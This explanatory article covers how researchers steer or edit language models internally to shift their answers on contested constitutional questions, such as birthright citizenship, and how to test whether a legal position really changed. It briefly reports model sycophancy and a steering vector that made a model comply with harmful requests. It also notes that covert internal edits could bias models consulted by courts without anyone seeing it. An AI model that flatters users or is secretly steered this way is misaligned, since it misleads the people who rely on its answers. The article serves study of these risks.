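# Changing a language model's answers to contested legal questions from inside the model, and how to tell whether its position has changed

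## What does it mean to shift a model's legal position from inside?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer legal questions, including questions on which judges disagree. The familiar way to change such an answer is to rewrite the question or add an instruction to it. People with access to a model's inner workings can instead leave the question unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes while processing it. If the answer then changes, the model may now treat a whole family of legal questions differently, or it may only be using different vocabulary. Determining which has happened requires some knowledge of both the law and how the models work.

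The legal example here is *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), in which the nine justices of the US Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution grants citizenship to children born in the country to parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that treated that phrase as excluding such children.

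Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, took "jurisdiction" to mean the power to govern, a meaning he found in an 1865 edition of Webster's dictionary and an 1812 decision by Chief Justice Marshall. Nearly everyone on American soil is subject to that power, with narrow exceptions such as the families of foreign diplomats, so the children are citizens. Justice Thomas, in dissent, tied the word to domicile, a person's legal home. On his reading, a visitor's child belongs to the country where the parents are domiciled, and the clause does not cover that child.

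Both opinions accept that the clause incorporated background principles of the common law and that citizenship depends on allegiance, but they disagree about what allegiance meant. Both also rely on Senators Howard and Trumbull. Roberts quotes Howard, who introduced the clause, as saying that it declared what was already the law, while Thomas quotes him as saying that the jurisdiction in question had to be "full and complete".

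A contested legal question is one on which competent lawyers or judges disagree after reading the same law and the same facts. Many legal questions are not contested. The Congressional Research Service's *Modes of Constitutional Interpretation* (2018) cites the rule that a president must be at least 35 as a provision that leaves little room for disagreement. It contrasts this rule with the Second Amendment, whose wording does not settle whether the right to bear arms depends on service in a militia.

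A model's legal position is a stable tendency to answer related legal questions one way across wordings, cases and tasks. A question can stay contested after a court has ruled on it. A model that gives the majority's holding when a user asks for current law is only reporting the law, and dissenting justices would report the same holding while rejecting the majority's reading of the Constitution. To find out whether the model leans one way, a researcher has to ask it more than once what the disputed clause means.

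### Outcome, method and argument

Judges defend their answers with interpretive methods, which are views of how to read law. Originalism is the view that the Constitution's words keep the meaning they had at adoption, and that judges should recover it. Some originalists look for what the enactors intended, but Pruss and Allen (2025) note in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that most now look for the words' ordinary public meaning at the time.

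Living constitutionalism is the view that the Constitution's broad phrases take on new content as society changes. The Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Scalia, a critic, who described a body of law that "grows and changes from age to age", and Justice Brennan, who defended adapting overarching principles to new social circumstances.

Textualists give the words of a statute, contract or constitution the ordinary meaning they had for reasonable people at the time of writing. They do not usually ask what the drafters had in mind. Purposivists prefer the reading of a statute that advances its purpose (Brannon, 2023, *Statutory Interpretation*). Both camps say they are carrying out the legislature's will, but they disagree about how to do it.

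Pruss and Allen use the familiar example of a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". A textualist with a dictionary might conclude that the sign bans baby strollers, because a stroller is a means of carrying something. Another textualist might reply that hardly anyone would call a stroller a vehicle in that setting. A purposivist would ask what harm the rule is meant to prevent, and would probably allow the stroller. So an interpretive method narrows the range of arguments but doesn't always determine the result.

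A judge's opinion or a model's answer may contain an outcome (the child is a citizen, or is not), an interpretive method (read the words as people understood them in 1868) and a supporting argument (a dictionary entry or a senator's speech). Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Roberts and Thomas both argue from what the words meant in 1868 but reach opposite outcomes. Justice Jackson joined the majority opinion in full and added her own argument, based on the conventions at which Black Americans had claimed citizenship by birth in the decades before the amendment. She did something similar in a February 2026 case about whether an emergency-powers statute lets the president impose tariffs, where, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), she offered legislative history as a further basis for the Court's reading of the statute.

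Justice Kavanaugh's opinion in the citizenship case shows how scoring a model's answers by outcome alone can miss a difference in legal position. He agreed that the executive order was unlawful because it conflicted with a federal statute, but concluded that it did not violate the Constitution. Coyle (2026), in *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement*, therefore counts the case as 6–3 on the order and 5–4 on the Constitution. A test that asked only "Is the order lawful?" would record Kavanaugh and Roberts as holding the same position.

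### What there is to change inside a model

A user might ask a model, "Is a child born in Ohio to parents on tourist visas a citizen at birth? Answer Yes or No." The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

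Each layer reads the vector for every token, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream. If h is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, a is what the layer's attention heads contribute and m is what its MLP contributes, then the vector that leaves the layer is

h + a + m.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. This is how the vector at the end of the question can reflect the words "tourist visas" from the middle. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each computing a single number from the vector and adding its own pattern to the stream, scaled by that number.

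After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between scores. The logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" is the logit margin between the two answers. If the margin is 2, "Yes" is e² times as likely as "No", or about 7.4 times. A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 still leaves "Yes" favoured, but a much smaller fall from 0.2 to −0.2 changes the favoured answer to "No". Counting flipped answers and measuring the margin can therefore give quite different impressions of the same intervention.

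A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each text. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which determine how each layer computes and don't change from one text to the next.

An internal intervention changes a model's activations or weights directly and leaves the prompt as it was. An instruction such as "answer as an originalist would" also changes the activations, but it does so by adding tokens to the prompt. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can also add a vector at a chosen layer while the model runs, pushing the output towards one kind of answer. That change lasts only as long as the experimenter keeps applying it. A change to the weights, for instance through further training, persists in every later conversation. Both methods require access that an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does not have.

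### Moving an answer and finding where it comes from

Claims about such interventions tend to conflate two ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that an internal change can alter the model's answer to a contested legal question while the prompt stays the same. The second, localisation, is that the model's position depends on an identifiable part of the model, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a direction in the residual stream.

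Changing a model's answer does not show where its position is located. Later layers depend on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so a strong enough push at almost any point may change the output. The added vector might raise the score of the word "No" on every topic, or make the model more likely to side with governments. Either would flip the citizenship answer along with many others. The vote in the citizenship case is roughly analogous. Any one of the five justices in the majority could have flipped the constitutional ruling by voting the other way, but that doesn't mean the ruling was located in that one justice.

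Finding the part of a model that an answer depends on does not guarantee that anyone can shift the answer to a different position. Suppose that deleting a few attention heads reliably destroys a model's tendency to favour one reading of a legal clause. The tendency then depends on those heads, but the damaged model may answer at random or explain that scholars disagree instead of taking the opposite position. Activations can also contain information that the model does not use. A researcher might train a simple classifier to recognise from the activations at one layer whether a passage is originalist, and then find that changing those same activations does not alter any of the model's rulings.

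A model may also have no position on a contested legal question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden put the questions from two Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now long superseded. The two models' answers largely agreed, but both models reversed their answers in every case when given counterarguments that any first-year law student could make. An answer that changes so easily is weak evidence of a stable tendency, so an intervention that flips it has not necessarily changed a position the model held.

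An intervention can also produce a surface shift, which is a change in vocabulary, tone or cited authority without a matching change in what the model decides. For example, a model might at first answer the citizenship question in the language of living constitutionalism. After the intervention, it writes about original public meaning and cites Webster's dictionary and the debates of 1866, but still concludes that the child is a citizen. On a range of other constitutional cases, it also starts to write like an originalist but rules as it did before.

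The other cases in that example are needed because the citizenship answer alone can't show whether the model's method has changed. Roberts reached the same result by arguing from the meaning of the words in 1868, so a model that had thoroughly adopted originalism might reach it too. Only cases where the choice of method affects the result can distinguish a new method from a new writing style, and choosing them well is a large part of testing for a changed position. The outcome can also change while the reasoning stays the same. A model might reproduce Roberts's reasoning step by step and then end with "No", which would hardly count as a change of legal view.

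### Why a hidden lean matters to courts

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He proposed that judges looking for a term's ordinary meaning should consider consulting models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit". According to Pruss and Allen, who argue against the proposal, his reasons were that the models are trained on many kinds of everyday language, can take context into account, and can be used by anyone.

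Scholars who favour using language models to measure how the public uses legal terms have asked a model what share of people would call a bicycle a vehicle, or measured how close together the model's vectors for "bicycle" and "vehicle" lie. The results of both methods correlate with a survey of 2,800 English speakers, which is respectable for a narrow task. The critics Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert answer that too little is known about the training data to say whose usage the models reflect. Pruss and Allen grant, for the sake of argument, that the match with public usage could be very good, but they object that deciding how a legal term applies is a value judgement, which no measurement of usage can make for the judge.

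If interpreting a legal text requires a value judgement, then a model that interprets one has in effect made that judgement, and the reader may not notice. Coan and Surden warn that confident, neutral-sounding prose can hide such choices from the officials who rely on it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call one form of this "normative smuggling", in which the model resolves a disputed term by criteria the user did not choose and the answer reads as though no choice had been made. They also point out that some judges have already begun to use models for legal interpretation.

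Manipulation is harder to detect when it is done inside the model. Newsom thought that models were "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries and canons", at least where the judge documents the research. That documentation would normally consist of the prompts and replies. It would not reveal that someone had added a vector at a middle layer or changed the weights through further training to favor one position, because the prompt would read the same either way. It would also not reveal an unintended leaning left by ordinary training. A litigant who suspected either would have to examine the model itself, starting with how it answers many related questions when nobody has interfered with it.

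## How do models answer contested legal questions when nothing is changed?

An intervention can shift a model's legal position only if the model already has one. A model may give the same answer every time because it has memorized the case's outcome, and its answers may vary between runs if it hasn't. Researchers have found signs of both. They have also found that models with downloadable weights, which are the only ones most outsiders can intervene on, change their answers to hard legal questions far more readily than the leading commercial models do.

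### Remembering how the case came out

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced LePhilBench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built from US Supreme Court cases. They collected 489 cases that the Court decided between December 2005 and June 2025, keeping only those with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent. Each case therefore supplies two opinions that give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question.

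For 110 of the cases, three annotators with legal training read both opinions and labelled each on fourteen dimensions that a law professor had helped design. For each dimension, they chose one of two opposing tendencies or "Unknown/Hard to Say".

| Subject | One tendency | Opposed tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Law and morality | Natural law | Legal positivism |
| Role of government | Modern American conservatism | Modern American liberalism |
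| Equality | Formal (same treatment for all) | Substantive (correcting disadvantage) |
| Rules or consequences | Formalism | Pragmatism |
| Role of judges | Restraint | Activism |
| Procedure or outcome | Proceduralism | Substantivism |
| Government power | Scepticism | Deference |
| Precedent | Following it | Revising it as conditions change |
| Text or purpose | Textualism | Purposivism |
| Constitutional meaning | Originalism | Living constitutionalism |
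| Freedom or order | Negative liberty | Positive order |
| Majorities and minorities | Majoritarianism | Counter-majoritarianism |
| Individual rights | Near-absolute | Balanced against public interests |
| Uniformity | One consistent meaning | Several reasonable meanings |

The annotators produced 9,240 labels, and any two of them agreed 69.08% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, so Zheng and colleagues also report Fleiss' κ, which corrects for it:

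κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement annotators would reach if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' κ was 0.474, which statisticians conventionally call moderate. Solving for Pₑ from κ and P gives about 41%.

The annotators agreed most often, at 76% to 81%, on five dimensions that include text against purpose and rules against consequences. They agreed least on equality (50.8%) and on conservatism against liberalism (53.3%). Trained readers can therefore often recognise textualism, which should help anyone trying to show that an intervention has made a purposivist model textualist. Zheng and colleagues gave the same labelling task to ten models from 2026, which agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.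 So a current model can probably label the method of an opinion about as well as a law student, but this doesn't show which method the model itself favours.

Their other task comes closer to that. The models read the facts of each of the 110 cases and the key legal question, then predicted how an unnamed justice would answer. In one condition they also received a profile, made up of numbers summarising the fourteen tendencies in that justice's earlier opinions. In the control condition they received no profile and nothing to indicate which side the justice had taken.

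Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer in 90.88% of cases on average, ranging from 76.67% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 96.67% for Claude Opus 5. Always giving the more common answer, "Yes" or "No", would have matched the Court in only 57.27% of cases. The prompt told the models not to use information from the actual outcome.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the judgments. They did not test this on unfamiliar cases, and a model could also match the Court by predicting its decisions very well. Other evidence makes skilled prediction a less likely explanation. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. The models did surprisingly well in some respects, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from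 the Court's usual ideological line-up, and they predicted too many ideologically divided decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, disguised their cases, and their three models agreed with the real courts only 46% to 54% of the time. The comparison is loose because those were older models and appeals-court cases, but it would take a great deal of legal skill to explain the gap between roughly 50% and 91%.

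If the models are recalling holdings, a researcher who experiments on famous cases could mistake a damaged memory for a new legal position. For example, adding a vector to the activations might damage the model's memory of Supreme Court decisions, and many of its answers would then flip away from the Court's.

The profile results suggest that the profiles did more than disturb the models' recall. Every test case has a justice on each side, so a model that ignores the justice scores exactly 50% overall, whatever it remembers. Disturbing its recall would make it agree less with the Court and more with the dissent, but its overall score would stay at 50%. With the profiles, accuracy on the Court's opinions fell by 7.94 points to 82.94%, while accuracy on the dissents rose by 31.42 points to 40.55%, which brought overall accuracy to 61.74%. When the profile described a dissenter, however, the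 models gave the Court's answer more often than not.

The gain was still 10.14 points when the profile left out the conservatism–liberalism dimension, compared with 11.9 points for a full profile built the same way, so the improvement did not depend only on politics.

### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme began with 500 federal appeals decisions in which a three-judge panel split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They instructed o1 to change the names of people and companies, present both sides with equal strength and give no hint of who had won. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which party should prevail, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words. They used 2024 versions of these models, which their makers have since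 replaced.

When asked each question 20 times at temperature 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0, a model should always pick the highest-scoring token, so its 20 answers to a question should be identical.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly why. One possible cause is rounding error, which varies with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Another is that different servers handle different requests. A tiny numerical difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But these models wrote a long analysis before deciding, which presumably included many points where two tokens were that close and a different choice could change the argument.

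These percentages use a strict definition that counts a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differs. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a disproportionate share of the unstable questions drew nearly unanimous answers, so the 43% for GPT-4o includes questions that it almost always answered the same way. The models were also often unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, although that is about twice the 11.5 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. A researcher who wants questions that a model answers consistently would therefore have to test that model rather than rely on another model's results.

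A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not. Because these models produced well-reasoned opinions for both sides without any intervention, one such opinion for the other side after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention caused it.

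A stable position should hold when the question is reworded, not only when it is repeated. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench*. They wrote 138 insurance scenarios similar to the trampoline dispute in *Snell*, each in nine forms, and put them to GPT-4 and 14 models with downloadable weights. Some forms asked "yes or no" and others "no or yes", some added a "not", and some offered lettered options in either order. These small changes could lead to "wildly different conclusions". The questions were about how ordinary speakers use a word, which is a narrower matter than how to read a constitution, but there is no obvious reason to expect answers to constitutional questions to be less sensitive to wording.

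### Telling a model which method to use

In their simulation, Coan and Surden prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as Supreme Court justices and write three-page opinions, each opening with a clear yes or no. The questions were whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional (*Dobbs*) and whether to overrule the 2003 decision that allowed universities to consider race in admissions (*Students for Fair Admissions*).

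When the prompt named no interpretive method, both models followed the existing precedents on abortion and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal living constitutionalists in the manner of Justices Brennan and Marshall. When a single sentence in the prompt described them as committed to original public meaning, both models ruled against both precedents.

Coan and Surden also tried a longer description of originalism, in which the original meaning is often unclear and judges may then turn to precedent or moral reasoning. With that prompt, both models went back to protecting abortion. The article is inconsistent about affirmative action. In its table, both models vote to overrule the 2003 decision, but in its discussion, they follow precedent.

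A few sentences of instruction were therefore enough to decide the outcome, at least on abortion. When a model followed precedent by default, it may have done so only because the prompt asked for opinions based on the law as of June 1, 2022, shortly before the Court decided *Dobbs*. When told to be originalists, both models struck down affirmative action, even though Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Coan and Surden suggest that the models may have associated originalism with political conservatism, in which case the instruction changed the political slant of the answers as well as the interpretive method.

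*AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) gives one example in which two models, without any instruction on interpretive method, appeared to choose different ones. Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment, which bars the peacetime quartering of soldiers in private homes without the owner's consent, stops a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT answered that a governor is not a soldier, which looks like textualism, while Claude answered that the amendment protects homes from the government more generally, which looks like purposivism. A single question can't show that either model reads other provisions in the same way.

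Coan and Surden obtained reversals with counterarguments, but a model could easily take the challenge they reproduce as a request for a different answer. Every argument in it supports the other side, and the message ends by telling the model to rewrite its decision. They did not include a comparison in which the model was asked only to reconsider, and they call the simulation illustrative and "not a robust experiment".

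### How far argument moves a model

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested persuasion with more controls and newer models. They used 15 split appellate decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, including several models tested at both a higher and a lower reasoning setting.

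Suttle and Lillis first asked for decisions based only on the facts and the legal issue. They then supplied an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side the model had rejected, either without the model's earlier decision or in a conversation that included it. In a separate test, they showed the judges arguments for both sides and swapped the order of the parties. The table gives results for seven of the twenty set-ups.

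| Judge model | Gave its usual answer, no arguments | Reversed after one-sided argument | Reversed when also shown its earlier decision | Reversed when party order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more thinking) | 97% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 93% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (more thinking) | 92% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 94% | 93% | 69% | 26% |
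| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 86% | 72% | 78% | 31% |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 86% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 72% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

The first column comes closest to updating the 2024 instability figures, but the two are not directly comparable because Suttle and Lillis report how often a model gave its more common answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted the questions to which a model did not always give the same answer.

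With nothing changed, Qwen3-32B gave its usual answer 94% of the time, but it dropped that answer in 93% of trials after reading a single argument for the other side. Repeating a question measures how consistently a model answers it, but is evidently a poor test of how firmly the model will hold to that answer.

A one-sided argument reversed 72% to 93% of decisions across the eight set-ups with downloadable weights, compared with 7% to 19% across the six set-ups of large commercial models. Some of the reversals in Magistral Small must be ordinary instability, since its answers were fairly often inconsistent anyway, but instability can't explain much of the result in Qwen3-32B. Experiments on internal intervention mostly use small models with downloadable weights. If a paragraph of argument can reverse such a model's decision, reversing it by changing the model's activations is less impressive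 than it sounds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to abandon its earlier decision when it was shown that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reversed their decisions, even in conversation, so the universal reversals found in the 2024 simulation no longer occur in all leading models.

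In the main experiment, each judge read arguments from two competing advocates, and the advocates were themselves models of varying skill. For a pair of advocates who won m₁ and m₂ times in n trials, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score is 0 if both advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20, so the better advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest scores, but more than half its verdicts changed when the parties swapped places. This suggests that its scores were low because it could not tell the arguments apart, not because it was hard to persuade.

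The same experiment provides the best evidence that models lean one way on particular hard cases. When the advocates had not seen the arguments from the original litigation, each judge model showed a statistically significant preference for one party in at least 7 of the 15 cases, and one model did so in 14. These preferences persisted across many different pairs of arguments, so they are more than noise. But a preference in a single case is not enough for a legal position, which also requires the model to answer related cases in the same direction.

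Suttle and Lillis found one possible hint of a preferred method of interpretation in the judge models. Submissions that argued mainly from the text of the law won more often than those that argued mainly from its purpose. But it would be premature to call the judge models textualists, because the text-based submissions may have won by being better argued. GPT-5.1, generally the most persuasive advocate, relied mainly on text in about 35% of its submissions, compared with about 14% for GPT-4o, the least persuasive. The labels for each submission's main argument are also unreliable, because the model that assigned them matched the human-checked label only half the time.

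### Where an existing lean might come from

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, looked for the source of such leanings. They started from a survey in which political scientists asked Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court had sided with the worshippers, as did 77.4% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats.

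Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions 30 times each, using six wordings, and recorded how often each model supported the Court. The models are now old, and the best known are GPT-4o and Llama 3. The researchers then searched five large collections of training text for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

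The link to training data was clearest for two versions of OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on one of these collections, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma's leanings at 0.63 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the survey respondents. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its answers correlated about as well with those of Democratic respondents (0.48) as with the closest public approximation of its training data (0.53).

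This fits the idea that a lean comes from the training text and is in the weights before anyone writes a prompt, but the evidence is only correlational. GPT-4o's answers also matched Dolma more closely than they matched public opinion. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, so the match might reflect attitudes common across the internet. Llama 3 70B rated the documents, and its own leanings may have affected the ratings. The survey asked people which outcome they agreed with, which a partisan can answer without any view on how to read the Constitution.

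### What each way of measuring an answer misses

These studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Most of them force the model to name a party or pick "Yes" or "No". This makes answers easy to score but prevents the model from saying that the law is unsettled, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may respond differently in open discussion. The choice can also contradict the model's reasoning. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally named a different party on the last line from the one its analysis had supported.

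The logit margin can register a shift too small to change the model's answer. Measuring it requires access to the model's scores, and usually a prompt that makes the model answer at once. Purushothama and colleagues ended their questions with a cue such as "Final answer is:" and added up the probabilities of the various ways to write "yes" and "no". They found this more robust than extracting answers from the generated text, though neither measure reliably matched human judgements of ordinary meaning. A margin taken at the first token also does not show what the model would answer after three pages of analysis. Part of the margin may come from a general bias toward the word "yes", so it helps to ask the negated question as well.

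Repeated sampling can include that analysis, because the model writes a full answer each time. What it measures depends on the temperature. If the model answers with a single token, "Yes" is e^(margin/T) times as likely as "No", where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 0.2 produces "Yes" about 55% of the time and a margin of 2 about 88% of the time. At a temperature of 0, both should produce "Yes" every time. So the 30 samples at temperature 1 in the survey comparison estimate how strongly a model leans. The 20 samples at temperature 0 in the appeals-court study mostly detect how easily numerical noise can change the answer. Neither set of samples shows which legal argument, if any, produced the lean.

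A full written opinion is the only one of these formats that shows a method and a supporting argument as well as an outcome. It is also the hardest to score. The LePhilBench annotators reached only moderate agreement on what kind of reasoning an opinion contained. Two research assistants working for Suttle and Lillis counted the separate arguments in 50 submissions, and their counts matched for only one. Long opinions also take time to read, which tempts researchers to collect only one per prompt, and they can't tell from one opinion whether the next would reach the opposite outcome. Coan and Surden add that a model's account of its own reasoning is not necessarily accurate, so the verdict may not rest on the arguments in the opinion.

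## How can a model's answers be changed without instructing it?

To change a model's answer to a legal question without altering the question, researchers edit the activations that lead to the answer. Most add a vector computed from contrasting texts, but they can also remove a direction from the activations, copy in activations from another run, or adjust a few of the model's components. Many of these methods use instructions at an earlier stage, so whether the model has been instructed depends on whether that stage is counted.

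### Steering with a difference of means

Suppose a researcher wants to push a model from purposivism towards textualism. She collects two sets of texts, perhaps fifty passages that interpret statutes by their wording and fifty that interpret the same statutes by their purpose. She runs the model on every passage and records the residual-stream vector at one layer, often at the last token. Then she averages the vectors in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

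v = mean(textualist passages) − mean(purposivist passages)

Features the two sets share, such as their subject matter, should mostly cancel out, but any difference between them stays in v, including differences she didn't intend. If the textualist passages cite more dictionaries, v will partly be a direction for citing dictionaries.

To use the vector, she gives the model a new question and, while the model processes it, replaces the vector h at the chosen layer with

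h′ = h + αv.

The later layers process h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it. A positive steering strength α should push the output towards textualism, and a negative one away from it.

An invented model with only two numbers in its activations shows the arithmetic. After the model reads a yes-or-no question, its activation vector is h = (0.5, 1.0). The logit margin between "Yes" and "No" is a weighted sum of the two numbers in h, with weights (0.8, −0.6). The steering vector is v = (1, 0).

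| What the researcher does | Resulting vector | Margin | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Adds v once (α = 1) | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 65% |
| Subtracts v once (α = −1) | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0 | 27% |
| Ablates v | (0, 1.0) | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 35% |

Each unit of v adds 0.8 to the margin, whatever v represents. Adding the vector (0, −1), which is unrelated to v, would also flip the answer, because it raises the margin to 0.4. In a real model, many layers lie between the edit and the answer, so the edit's effect is much harder to predict from the vector alone.

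The last row of the table uses ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding one. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, which is 0.5 here, and the formula removes that amount. Subtracting v instead removes the same amount on every question, even when h barely extends along v. Ablation is therefore the better test of whether an answer depended on v, but it can't push the model towards the opposite view. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, h′ = h − UUᵀh removes all of them at once.

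### Other ways to edit activations

Instead of subtracting averages, the researcher can train a probe on the same recorded activations. From a passage's activation h, the probe estimates the log odds that the passage is textualist as w·h + b, where w is the learned weights and b is a constant. The estimate rises fastest along w, so she can use w as her steering vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches, which generally produce different directions. A difference of means mostly reflects whatever differs most between the two sets of texts, while a probe gives the most weight to whatever separates them most reliably, which may be a small difference that the model doesn't use when it answers.

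Some researchers edit only a few components. Hiramatsu and colleagues mention inference-time intervention, a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with truthful answers. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance*, work on a smaller scale still. They compare the activations of a late MLP layer on two nearly identical prompts and pick the one, five or ten entries that differ most, which they call neurons. They then change each chosen entry j to

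h′ⱼ = hⱼ + αsⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ sets the size of the nudge to suit the layer's usual spread of values. The sign sⱼ is +1 or −1, and a small trial push determines which.

Activation patching changes an answer without a steering vector, by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on prompt A, then runs it on prompt B and overwrites the vector at one layer and token with the corresponding vector from A, so that h′ = h_A. Prompt A might be the citizenship question with parents on tourist visas, and prompt B the same question with parents who are permanent residents. If the patch makes the model answer B as it answered A, the overwritten vector carried something the answer depended on. But the patch replaces everything the vector encodes, including the facts of the case, so it is more useful for tracing where an answer comes from than for giving a model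 a new interpretive method.

A sparse autoencoder supplies directions that nobody had to define in advance. It is a small network that translates an activation vector x into a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = g(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function g sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ approximates x. Each column of W₂ is the direction for one feature, and a researcher can add that column to the residual stream like any other steering vector.

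Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such features, lists one in Google's Gemma 3 27B with the automatically generated label "legal court cases and documents". It also lists one in the much older GPT-2 for judicial opinions and Supreme Court justices. The GPT-2 feature raises the scores of tokens such as "justices", "upholding" and "dissent". It raises "Scalia" and "Gins", presumably the start of "Ginsburg", by similar amounts, although the two justices read the Constitution very differently. Adding this feature would probably make a model sound more like a court without favouring any way of deciding cases.

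Hiramatsu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split steering vectors into components. A single vector often mixes several concepts, and they cite earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests. They train the autoencoder on differences between positive and negative activations, so its features are candidate components of the steering vector. In one test, they found refusal-related components in a vector for unsafe answers, and removing them changed the model's behaviour. In principle, a legal researcher could use the method to separate reading a statute closely from citing a dictionary.

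Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, by training the model further on examples such as a collection of originalist opinions. It can be much stronger than simple steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares methods on a benchmark of 500 concepts, scored from 0 to 2. With the small model Gemma 2 2B, steering with a difference of means scored 0.18, fine-tuning 0.71 and an ordinary prompt 0.73.

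Fine-tuning can also produce a steering vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences to get a vector they could add to the original's activations. Because both models received the same text, the vector can't reflect differences in wording.

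### Choosing the layer, the token and the strength

At a very early layer, the model has computed little about the question, and at a very late one, few layers remain for a change to affect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) chose layer 40 because a probe's accuracy had levelled off there and half the network came after it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used an injection point about two-thirds of the way through the network.

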